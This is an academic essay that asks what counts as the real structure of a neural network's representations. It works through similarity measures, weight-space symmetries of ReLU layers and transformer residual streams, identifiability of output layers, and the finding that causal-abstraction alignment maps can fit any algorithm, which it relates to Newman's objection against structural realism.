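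Shi and colleagues also challenge the calibration. The procedure judges the best-matching layers of two models against the highest chance level among all the layer pairs, though those layers may have a low chance level themselves. For example, if one pair of models has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, its calibrated score is 0.20. If a pair of larger models has a raw score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65, its calibrated score is 0.14, so it now scores lower than the first pair. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration turned the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from features of the individual models, without comparing any two. When they fixed the layers in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

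This explanation does not seem to apply to the debiased version of CKA, whose chance level is zero at any width. Shi and colleagues' formula implies that debiased scores of shuffled layers would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 on 1,024 inputs, so calibration should barely change debiased scores. But in Gröger and colleagues' results, calibration lowered the correlation for debiased CKA from 0.65 to −0.01. If both groups mean the same estimator, that trend disappeared for some reason other than a growing chance level.

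Koepke and colleagues also challenged the evidence for shared neighbours, reporting in 2026 that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of inputs, up to a million pairs, if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays fixed. Shi and colleagues trace the collapse at least partly to a change of scale. Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, but among a million they are the nearest 0.001%, and two models may agree at the first scale but not at the second. In their tests with sentence encoders, the overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the number of inputs. Whether one input is among another's ten nearest neighbours depends on which other inputs are in the set, so an Aristotelian realist has to specify the scale at which the neighbourhoods are supposed to be real.

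### Does convergence show that a structure is real?

If convergence is the test, as Worrall's reasoning suggests, the best candidate on present evidence is the pattern of neighbours at a scale of about 1% of the inputs.

Weaker structure is easier for networks to share. If two networks agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every neighbour set. Gröger and colleagues accept that the Platonic hypothesis implies their own. In the weakest case, Newman's, only the number of inputs is left to share. A realist who counted only agreement would therefore always have to prefer the weaker structure.

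Two unrelated models would share only about 1% of their mutual nearest neighbours by chance, which partly answers this worry. But correcting for chance doesn't put the measures on a common scale. Gröger and colleagues compare each measure only with itself, before and after calibration, because CKA and mutual nearest neighbours have different invariances. Their results support the claim that neighbour overlap grows with capability more reliably than calibrated CKA does, but not the claim that models share more neighbourhood structure than distance structure, because that comparison would require a common unit.

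Shared data could also explain the agreement. The shuffling test distinguishes agreement from coincidence, but it can't identify the cause of the agreement. A network that relied on a telltale pixel would pass if its distances matched those of an ordinary network. Images and captions come from the same world and often from the same web pages, so vision and language models may learn the same statistics. In the idealised model that Shi and colleagues use to analyse the Platonic hypothesis, the similarity that a network learns reflects how often inputs occur together in its data. A Platonist could welcome this, since those statistics are part of reality. But if shared data explains the agreement, convergence is evidence that the networks represent the same features of the data, and not yet evidence about which relations among the activations represent them.

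Networks may agree on distances, and not only on their order, because they were trained with the same objective. Shi and colleagues compare two contrastive learners, which are models trained to place inputs that occur together close to each other. The two use different loss functions on data with the same statistics. Under the conditions of their theorem, and with enough data, both learn the same order of distances. But when the first learner's squared distance is D, the second's is 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a setting called the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Two learners with the same objective would also agree on the distances themselves.

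If we count as real only what survives a change of objective, then the order of the distances in this example is real, but their values are an accident of training. The order covers distant pairs as well as local neighbourhoods. Agreement on distances among networks trained on the same objective would then be weak evidence that the distances matter. However, the example is idealised, and Shi and colleagues report that networks outside the theorem's conditions contradicted several of their predictions.

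A common cause need not undermine the argument if the cause is the task itself. *Contravariance Theory* develops the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so the networks that solve them can differ less. On this view, networks converge because success requires the structure, an explanation close to the original no-miracles argument. But vision and language models learn different tasks, and the correlation between capability and shared neighbours does not show that shared neighbours contribute to capability. Larger models might share more neighbours as a by-product of better training on overlapping data.

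A lack of convergence also doesn't show that a structure is unreal. Even if Gröger and colleagues are right that distances do not become more alike as models improve, each network may still use its own distances to produce its output. Convergence is evidence about what networks have in common, but a realist about a single network's representation needs to know what that network uses.

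## What do a network's architecture and training leave undetermined?

An engineer can change a network's weights so that a layer's activations change but the output stays the same for every input. This shows, without comparison to any other network, that the changed features made no difference to the output. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, derive a rule from this: a measure of similarity should ignore exactly the transformations that leave a model's output distribution unchanged. A structural realist can go further and hold that the structure of a representation is whatever stays the same under all these changes. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, compares such changes to gauge transformations in physics, which change the mathematical description of a system but nothing that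 anyone could measure.

This criterion needs a limit on the permitted changes. A table listing the network's output for every input computes the same function but has no layers, so if every replacement is allowed, only the function stays the same. The permitted changes usually keep the network's architecture, apply an invertible map to a layer's activations, and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate.

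### Symmetries of a layer of units

An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, z = Wx + b. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, define the intertwiner group of σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

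σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

In other words, applying A before the nonlinearity has the same effect as applying B after it. (The vectors here are columns, so matrices act from the left.)

Suppose an engineer picks such an A and replaces W with AW and b with Ab. The layer now computes σ(A(Wx + b)) = Bσ(Wx + b), so every activation vector h becomes Bh. B is invertible, so the engineer can cancel this change by replacing the next layer's weight matrix W₂ with W₂B⁻¹, which gives W₂B⁻¹Bh = W₂h.

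The size of the group depends on σ. If σ leaves every number as it is, any invertible A qualifies, and the group is GL(d). Many networks use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. For ReLU, the condition is much stricter:

- Let z be −1 for unit j and 0 for all other units. Then σ(z) = 0, so σ(Az) must also be 0. Since Az is minus the jth column of A, that column has no negative entries.
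- Let z be 1 for unit j and 0 elsewhere. Then σ(Az) is the jth column of A and Bσ(z) is the jth column of B, so A = B.
- Let z be 1 for unit j and −t for another unit k, with t positive. Then σ(z) is the same as in the previous case, so row i must satisfy a_ij = max(a_ij − t·a_ik, 0). This fails if a_ij and a_ik are both positive, so no row of A has two positive entries.

An invertible matrix with no negative entries and at most one positive entry per row has exactly one positive entry in each row and column. It permutes the units and multiplies each by its own positive number. Every such matrix commutes with ReLU, because max(cz, 0) = c·max(z, 0) for positive c. Godfrey and colleagues find the same group of matrices for ReLU, and only the permutations for the sigmoid function, which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1.

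If the layer in the opening example uses ReLU, halving network A's unit 1 counts as no change, although it alters the distances between the photographs. The quarter turn that produces network B preserves those distances, but it isn't in the group, and it gives the cat an activation of −2, which no ReLU layer can produce. By this criterion, a realist about distances is therefore wrong about both cases. The group preserves only the ratios among each unit's responses to the cat, the dog and the truck, which are 1 : 1 : 5 for one unit and 2 : 5 : 2 for the other.

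The ReLU group doesn't lie inside O(d), because it contains rescalings, but it has far fewer dimensions. With 512 units, it has 512 dimensions, compared with 130,816 for O(d) and 262,144 for GL(d).

### How much of the variation between networks is symmetry?

The criterion applies to versions of a network that compute exactly the same function. Separately trained networks compute slightly different functions, so whether they also differ mainly by these symmetries is an empirical question. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by stitching networks together. They connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small map, and trained only that map. They used 32 pairs of small convolutional networks that classified photographs with about 91% accuracy.

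When the connecting map could be any linear map plus a shift, the stitched network was almost as accurate as the originals. When the map could only permute and rescale the channels (the outputs of individual filters), accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. Rank-1 maps did much worse, even though they have more adjustable parameters. So permutations and rescalings account for much of the difference between the networks, but the lower accuracy of these restricted maps compared with general linear maps shows that units do not simply correspond one to one.

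Godfrey and colleagues built a version of the Procrustes similarity measure that ignores only permutations and positive rescalings. It gave lower scores than the usual rotation-invariant version at both an early layer (0.62 against 0.77) and a later one (0.44 against 0.51). Scores are expected to be lower when fewer alignments are allowed, so we can't tell from these numbers alone which measure is right.

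More direct evidence about axes comes from an experiment that rotated the activations of image networks and counted how many of the resulting directions matched a predefined visual concept. The count fell with rotation in a standard network with a ReLU after each block. It did not fall in a version trained without that ReLU, and it rose in a newer design that also lacks it. This suggests that unit axes are special where a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. But the networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable directions in any basis, so the ReLU seems to affect how many there are as well as where they lie.

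García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, used the same reasoning to design a measure. They standardise every unit, then describe each input by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, so that permuting or rescaling the units doesn't change the description. This improved stitching between models for different languages, but it loses invariance to most rotations. They argue that the loss is small in wide layers, because a permutation can approximate what a rotation does to a typical vector. However, the permutation varies from vector to vector, and a realist about relations among inputs needs a single permutation that works for all inputs.

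### The residual stream

Transformers, the design behind current language models, represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector of d numbers called the residual stream. Each block of the network reads this vector and adds something to it. Without normalisation, a block changes h to h + W_out F(W_in h), where W_in and W_out are the matrices it uses to read and write and F is everything it computes in between. If we replace h with Ah for any invertible A, W_in with W_in A⁻¹ and W_out with AW_out, the result is

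Ah + AW_out F(W_in A⁻¹Ah) = A(h + W_out F(W_in h)).

An invertible linear map A can change the residual stream without changing the network's output, if the weights that read from and write to the stream change to compensate. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) gives this as the reason researchers expected individual coordinates of the stream to have no special significance. Every block has to use the same A, because the stream adds together vectors written at different depths.

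Real transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it, which makes the group smaller. Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so it changes only the vector's length. For the weights to compensate for A, some matrix B must again satisfy N(Ah) = BN(h), where N is the normalisation. Bh must then point in the same direction as Ah for every h, so B must be a multiple of A. The length of Ah must therefore be a fixed multiple of the length of h, which leaves only rotations and reflections, combined with one overall scale. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives the same group. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that its method can exploit this group because a unit-by-unit nonlinearity does not usually follow the normalisation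 directly.

LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. Van Nierop shows that this restricts the rotations to those that leave the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged, and reversing every sign is also allowed.

This is almost the group for correlation distance. Leaving aside the learned adjustments that follow it, LayerNorm sends h to (h − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its d entries. Each normalised vector has squared length d, and the dot product of two of them is d times their Pearson correlation r. The squared distance between them is therefore d + d − 2dr = 2d(1 − r), or 2d times their correlation distance. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (12, 14, 16) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). A block that reads the stream through LayerNorm receives exactly the information about two inputs that correlation distance uses. This gives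 a mechanical justification for the all-ones direction, which seemed an arbitrary choice for RSA.

However, the justification covers only part of what correlation distance ignores, because each block adds its output to the unnormalised stream. For example, two inputs with the patterns (2, −2, 0) and (4, −4, 0) have a correlation of 1, so, other things being equal, the next block computes the same update for both. If that update is (0, 2, −2), the new patterns are (2, 0, −2) and (4, −2, −2), with a correlation of 0.87. Later blocks can therefore respond to a difference in scale between inputs, and only a scale common to all inputs makes no difference.

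Adding a constant to every entry of h changes only its mean. Later additions to the stream leave this shift unchanged, and each later LayerNorm removes it. If the network reads from the stream only through LayerNorm, the appropriate distance between patterns is therefore the Euclidean distance after subtracting each pattern's mean, up to one overall scale.

Both normalisations also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. In theory this changes nothing, because one can absorb the gains into the matrices that read the stream. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, considers the case where the gains must remain a separate list with one number per coordinate, as model files store them. A general rotation mixes the coordinates and so turns the list into a full matrix. If no two coordinates have identical gains throughout the network,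 the only rotations and reflections that preserve the list form are signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip some of their signs. Sweeney checked five public RMSNorm models and found that all of them meet this condition.

Sweeney also tested whether a small trained update to a language model could be moved to a relabelled copy of the model. The original model with the update had 94.5% accuracy on a sentiment task, and the copy had 94.4% when the update was moved by the correct signed permutation. With the right permutation but no sign flips, accuracy was 52.3%. Transferring information about particular coordinates requires the small group, although the network's function allows the large one.

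Linear parts inside a block have more freedom. An attention head scores the relevance of one token to another by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Applying any invertible linear map to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys leaves these scores unchanged, so the symmetry group is GL(d), where d is the head's dimension. Li and Shen note that some methods of encoding position restrict this group. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats symmetries of this kind as exact in linear submodules such as these and at best approximate for whole blocks.

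| Part of the network | Linear changes that leave the function intact |
|---|---|
| Layer with ReLU | Permutations and positive rescalings of units |
| Layer with a sigmoid | Permutations |
| Residual stream read through RMSNorm | O(d) and one overall scale |
| Residual stream read through LayerNorm | Members of O(d) that keep or reverse the all-ones direction, and one overall scale |
| Queries and keys of an attention head | Any invertible linear map of the queries, with its inverse transpose for the keys |

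Li and Shen used most of these symmetries to align separately trained transformers, then averaged their weights. Such averages usually perform badly without alignment. After alignment, the average of two language models with 160 million parameters had almost no extra loss on a text benchmark, and averages of models with billions of parameters had a little. But Li and Shen chose the continuous transformations by minimising the loss of the averaged models. The result therefore shows that well-performing alignments exist, but it doesn't show that the original networks were the same up to symmetry.

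### How training breaks the symmetries

Two networks with the same function can respond differently to further training. One reason is weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights. Rotations and reflections leave this penalty unchanged, since ‖WQᵀ‖² = ‖W‖² for any Q in O(d), as *Do Words Matter?* (2026) derives, but rescaling can change it. Suppose a ReLU unit's incoming weights have length 1 and its outgoing weights length 4, giving a penalty of 1 + 16 = 17. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged but reduces the penalty to 4 + 4 = 8.

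In general, the penalty is smallest when the two lengths are equal. Weight decay therefore selects one scale for each unit and leaves only the permutations of a ReLU layer undetermined. In an attention head, the equivalent query and key weights with the smallest penalty differ only by a rotation or reflection, so weight decay reduces GL to the orthogonal group.

The training algorithm can break rotational symmetry. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the vector that gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. If we rotate the weights, the gradient rotates with them, so training proceeds the same way up to rotation. Adam, a popular alternative, divides the change in each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, this gives every weight a change of about the same size, so the update generally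 doesn't rotate with the weights.

For example, if the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the first axis. If we rotate the weight vector by 45 degrees before training, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), but Adam's first step is still proportional to (1, 1). In the original coordinates, this step is proportional to (1, 0), so it points along the first axis. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) gives the same explanation for why Adam and similar methods don't respect rotations.

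Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that Adam does preserve the symmetry under signed permutations, the same group that Sweeney finds for RMSNorm with separate gains. Singh also compared copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56% of their size.

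This could explain why a few coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large features would spread over many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues found these outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a transformer with 200 million parameters. They also measured kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are. Across the coordinates of a token's vector, it should be about 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher, but it was almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation to the activations.

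Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- They replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that works identically in any rotated basis. The heavy tails remained.
- They rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream of the trained model. The loss hardly changed, which rules out a dependence on rounding errors when the model runs.
- They trained a model with one fixed random rotation between the stream and all of its blocks. It performed as well as the original. Its stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the tails were heavy in the rotated coordinates in which the blocks computed.

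They suspected that Adam was the cause but did not claim to have proved it. Caples and Neuhaus, in the forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with momentum, although the momentum run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The test is direct, but it involves one small model, and an excess kurtosis of 0 does not prove that no axes are special.

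The kurtosis results don't establish that individual coordinates are real, because the rotated model of Elhage and colleagues computes the same function as the original. The rotation preserves the few directions in which activations take extreme values and removes only their alignment with the coordinates. A realist about the structure that O(d) preserves can therefore accept everything the kurtosis results show about these directions. She must deny only that alignment with a coordinate matters for the representation.

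### What the outputs determine

There might be symmetries besides the ones we already know, so we would also like to know whether networks with the same function must be related by one of the known ones. This is a question of identifiability, the extent to which a model's input-output behaviour fixes its internal representation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answer it for the last layer of a large family of models, which includes most classifiers and language models. These models turn an input x into a vector f(x), assign each possible output y a vector g(y), and make the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)).

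Take two outputs a and b. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x), because the normalising constant cancels. If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities, then

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

If the vectors have d entries, we choose d pairs of outputs (a, b). The differences g(a) − g(b) form the columns of a matrix L, and the corresponding differences g′(a) − g′(b) in the other model form the columns of L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every x. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), so an invertible linear map relates the two representations.

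Roeder and colleagues call this proviso the diversity condition. It requires at least d + 1 possible outputs. Language models usually meet it. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last layer does not meet it, because the differences between the ten output vectors span at most nine dimensions. The activations can vary in at least 503 other dimensions without affecting any probability.

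The theorem gives the epistemic structural realist something close to what she needs. The probabilities alone determine the last representation up to an invertible linear map, and no further, because applying A to f and its inverse transpose to g leaves their dot products unchanged. This is much more than the number of inputs, which is all that Newman's objection would leave her. However, the theorem covers only the last layer, and it treats f and g as arbitrary functions, so a particular architecture may permit fewer maps.

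It also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that near equality isn't enough. Suppose a layer with two units places photographs of a cat, a dog, a truck and a ship at the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). In a second model, the positions of the dog and the truck are swapped. Each model gives every label an output vector of length 10 that points toward the label's photograph. Both models assign the correct label a probability above 0.9999, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, is below 0.001. But no linear map turns one arrangement into the other, and their CCA score is 0.50 instead of 1.00. Lengthening the output vectors brings the probabilities as close together as we like without changing the activations.

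The models still disagree about wrong answers. Given the cat photograph, the first model rates "dog" e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as "truck", and the second rates "truck" that much more likely than "dog". Both probabilities are tiny, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the disagreement little weight. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance between distributions, based on the variance of differences in log-probability, and prove that closeness by this distance implies similar representations. They also found that image classifiers that performed similarly well had substantially different representations, apparently through a mechanism like the one in their proof. On artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations. Whether two networks have nearly the same function therefore depends on how much weight the chosen distance gives to improbable answers.

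### A metric from the output vectors

Because GL(d) doesn't preserve distances, we can't tell from the identifiability theorem alone which photographs a network represents as similar. In 2023, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a way to obtain distances, using the causal inner product. This is a generalised dot product that makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently. For example, a word's gender and its language can vary independently, since replacing "king" with "queen" changes only the gender and replacing "king" with "roi" changes only the language.

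Also assuming statistical independence, they show that one such inner product is gᵀΣ⁻¹g′ for two output vectors and fᵀΣf′ for two activation vectors. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors g(y) over the vocabulary, with every token weighted equally. Their requirements leave a free positive number for each of d concept directions, and they set all these numbers to 1.

Every transformation in GL(d) preserves this inner product. If f becomes Af, then g becomes A⁻ᵀg, Σ becomes A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹, and (Af)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹)(Af′) = fᵀΣf′. The squared distance between two inputs is (f − f′)ᵀΣ(f − f′). This is the variance, over the vocabulary, of the difference between a token's log-probabilities after the two inputs. Nielsen and colleagues use the same variance in the analysis that leads to their distance between distributions.

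With the causal inner product, a structural realist can accept GL(d) and still speak of distances without choosing axes. This inner product takes its scale from the output vectors, whereas CCA uses a sample of inputs. But the distance depends only on the output probabilities, so it describes nothing about the last layer that the network's behaviour doesn't already show. The distance also weights rare and common tokens equally. The function doesn't determine this weighting or the choice to set the free numbers to 1.

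### Function, weights or training history?

By this criterion, different layers of a network can have different kinds of structure. A ReLU layer has unit profiles, a residual stream has distances and angles, and the last layer may have only linear relations. This is coherent, but it makes comparing layers awkward. Linear CKA, for instance, is unchanged by the transformations that make no difference to the output in a stream read through RMSNorm, but it changes with rescalings of single units in a ReLU layer, which also make no difference to the output. A better measure would have to treat the two layers differently.

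The criterion also depends on what a transformation must leave unchanged. For a stream with RMSNorm, the allowed transformations are O(d) with an overall scale if only the network's function must stay the same, and signed permutations if the stored gains must also keep their form. If the network's response to further training must stay the same as well, Adam points to signed permutations and gradient descent to O(d). Kornblith and colleagues argue that GL(d) is too large because gradient descent responds to scale. This argument also concerns how a network learns, and not what it computes once trained.

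The choice depends on what the structure is supposed to explain. The argument for the criterion was that a difference with no effect on the output can't explain the output, which supports counting only the function as real. Worrall's argument, however, concerns what recurs from one theory to the next. To explain why separately trained networks share a structure, a realist needs facts about training, because weight decay and the optimiser help determine which of many equivalent networks training finds. For example, a realist can explain a single network's answers without mentioning the axes that Adam favours, but needs those axes to explain why a few coordinates hold extreme values in one model after another.

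Even if only the function counts, the criterion doesn't imply that structure is just relations among inputs. When a transformation in GL(d) changes the activations, the matrices that multiply them change to compensate, so the score f(x)·g(y) and the response W₂h of each unit in the next layer stay the same. These products are relations between an input and the weights that process its representation, and the representation matrix X alone doesn't contain them. Rotating the activations without changing the weights changes these products, and usually the output.

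## Can interventions pick out the right structure?

A similarity score can depend on activations that the network never uses. Suppose the layer after network A's two units gives unit 2 a weight of zero everywhere. The cat (1, 2) and the dog (1, 5) are still 3 apart, and RSA, CKA and Procrustes all count that distance, although no later computation depends on it. An engineer can discover this with an intervention that overwrites the dog's activation of unit 2 with the cat's. When she runs the rest of the network, the output stays the same. If it had changed, she would know that the network uses the difference.

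One candidate for the structure of a representation is therefore the pattern of effects that interventions on the activations have on the output. This candidate follows the reply to Newman that admits only causal relations and so excludes the coin-tossed graph.

### Swapping the value of a variable

Causal abstraction is the relation between a network N and a simpler algorithm A when interventions on the one match interventions on the other under a map between their states. In symbols,

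τ(run(N, i)) = run(A, ω(i)),

where run(N, i) is the state of the network after intervention i, τ translates network states into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions. We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

Psychologists use the hierarchical equality task to test for abstract thought. A participant sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this task computes two variables, B₁ (whether the first two objects match) and B₂ (whether the last two match), then answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

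Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wire a small network by hand to implement this algorithm. In an adaptation of that network, whole numbers from 1 to 9 stand for the objects x₁ to x₄. Four units compute max(x₁ − x₂, 0), max(x₂ − x₁, 0), max(x₃ − x₄, 0) and max(x₄ − x₃, 0). The later layers compute |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), where p is the sum of the first two activations and q is the sum of the last two. The network outputs yes if the result is zero or less.

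| Input | Activations | First pair (B₁) | Second pair (B₂) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 3, 3 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | match | match | yes |
| 4, 4, 7, 2 | (0, 0, 5, 0) | match | differ | no |
| 6, 1, 3, 3 | (5, 0, 0, 0) | differ | match | no |
| 6, 1, 7, 2 | (5, 0, 5, 0) | differ | differ | yes |

To test whether units 1 and 2 hold B₁, we run the network on a base input (4, 4, 7, 2) and a source input (6, 1, 3, 3). Then we overwrite units 1 and 2 in the base run with their values from the source run, which gives hidden values of (5, 0, 5, 0). Now p = q = 5, the result is −9.9, and the network answers yes. The algorithm gives the same answer on the base input when we set B₁ to "differ", because B₂ is also "differ".

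Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such trials in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The four inputs give 16 combinations of base and source, including each input paired with itself. If we assign B₁ to units 1 and 2, all 16 swaps produce the predicted answer, so the IIA is 100%. If we wrongly assigned B₁ to units 1 and 3, each swap would copy the source's whole state, since units 2 and 4 are zero for all four inputs. The network would then give the source's answer, which matches the prediction only in the 8 cases where both inputs have the same B₂, so the IIA would be 50%.

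Trained networks rarely assign a variable to units this neatly. Suppose an engineer rotates units 1 and 3 by 45 degrees and adjusts the later weights to compensate. The activations of these two units become (3.54, 3.54) for the second row of the table and (3.54, −3.54) for the third. Swapping activations from the third row into the second now fails whichever units we choose. But if we undo the rotation, swap, and redo the rotation, the swap works again. The function we apply to the activations before the swap is the alignment map φ. It must be invertible, because after the swap we have to convert the result back into activations that the later layers can process.

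In distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others developed, a computer finds φ by training:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates that each variable will occupy after φ.
2. She draws a base and a source input, and runs the algorithm on the base with one variable set to its value for the source.
3. She makes the corresponding swap in the network, replacing that variable's coordinates of φ(base) with those of φ(source) and applying φ⁻¹ to the result.
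4. Gradient descent adjusts φ, but not the network's weights, to make the network's answer more like the algorithm's.
5. After many such trials, she measures the IIA on pairs that she did not use in training.

In the original method, φ is a rotation. Geiger and his colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality and found that rotated directions matched B₁ and B₂, but no sets of units did.

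### Comparing two networks by intervention

Model stitching uses interventions to relate two networks directly, without an intermediate algorithm. A researcher maps an activation vector h₁ of one network to T(h₁), feeds this into the later layers of the other, and trains T until the second network gives the first one's answers. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) warns against treating a successful stitch as evidence that two networks work in the same way. The map runs in only one direction, and it can use activity that has no effect on the first network's own behaviour. It also only has to produce a few activation vectors that are enough to give the right answers.

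The equality network illustrates the last point. Suppose another network represents only the final answer at the stitched layer. T could map its activations for all "yes" inputs to (0, 0, 0, 0) and for all "no" inputs to (5, 0, 0, 0). The stitched network would answer every input correctly, although the receiving network normally represents the two comparisons separately at that layer. Grant cites a finding that stitching can succeed even between networks trained on notably different tasks.

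Grant's alternative, Model Alignment Search, combines stitching with distributed alignment search. Each network gets its own invertible map, Q₁ or Q₂, into a common description. If D selects the coordinates that both networks are supposed to share, a swap from network 1 into network 2 gives

h₂′ = Q₂⁻¹((1 − D)Q₂h₂ + DQ₁h₁).

Training adjusts both maps so that swaps lead to the right behaviour in both directions between the two networks and within each one. Each network needs only one map, so comparing n networks takes n maps, whereas stitching every pair in both directions takes n(n − 1). Grant reports that the method can reveal differences in how recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, encode numbers for different tasks.

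This is close to what a structural realist about causal structure wants. The shared structure is the part of each representation that one can swap for the other's without changing behaviour, and the remaining coordinates may differ freely. But Grant considers only maps Q that combine a rotation or reflection with one overall scale, so the result, like a Procrustes similarity, is relative to O(d) and uniform scaling.

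### Every algorithm in every network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ may be any one-to-one map of a layer's activation space onto itself, causal abstraction holds between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
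- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads the network to give it without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
- The network already solves the task.

We can illustrate the proof with the four inputs in the table, numbered 1 to 4. For simplicity, we use a φ that describes the layer by two coordinates, and we let it send the activation vector of input k to (k, k). Either coordinate now identifies the input, so the first one alone determines B₁, or any other variable that an algorithm might compute from the input. We assign the first coordinate to B₁. Swapping from input 3 into input 2 then produces (3, 2), which belongs to no input, so we can choose which activation vector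 φ⁻¹ assigns to it. The algorithm predicts yes for this swap, so we choose an unused activation vector for which the later layers output yes. We choose vectors for the other eleven mixed pairs in the same way, and every swap then gives the predicted answer.

The general proof needs infinitely many such choices. An unused activation vector is always available, because countably many inputs yield only countably many mixed combinations, while uncountably many vectors lead to each answer. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the same step can be repeated for the algorithm's later variables. The predictions about swaps are stored in φ, and the network contributes only distinct activations and enough vectors for each answer.

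Sutter and colleagues tested whether such a map can be found in practice. They trained networks with three layers of 16 units on hierarchical equality and compared three kinds of map: the units as they are, orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections), and reversible neural networks, which are nonlinear but can be run backwards. With orthogonal matrices, the IIA for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original experiments. With reversible networks, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers vanished. The largest reversible networks also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights.

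They also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification. After a text such as "Ann and Ben went out. Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Ann". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Of the trained models, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with reversible networks as alignment maps, IIA reached 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, including 31 and 70 million. A randomly initialised model has not learned the task, so the alignment map must have learned it.

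The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the activations contained the information but the reversible networks were too small to exploit it. Geiger and colleagues remark that the maps were strikingly hard to find, but this was true only for that algorithm.

### Is this Newman's objection again?

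Newman's proof and that of Sutter and colleagues both work by carrying a structure over to a set along a one-to-one function, and they assume little about the set except that it has enough distinct members. Applied to a network, Newman's proof shows that every layer has every structure of the right size if we may choose the relations freely. Sutter and colleagues show that a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it that fits, if we may choose the variables freely.

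The later theorem about Ramsey sentences is a closer parallel. Solving the task corresponds to fitting the observable facts, and having enough units corresponds to having the right number of unobservable things. In both cases, the claim about hidden structure adds almost nothing to the claim about what can be observed.

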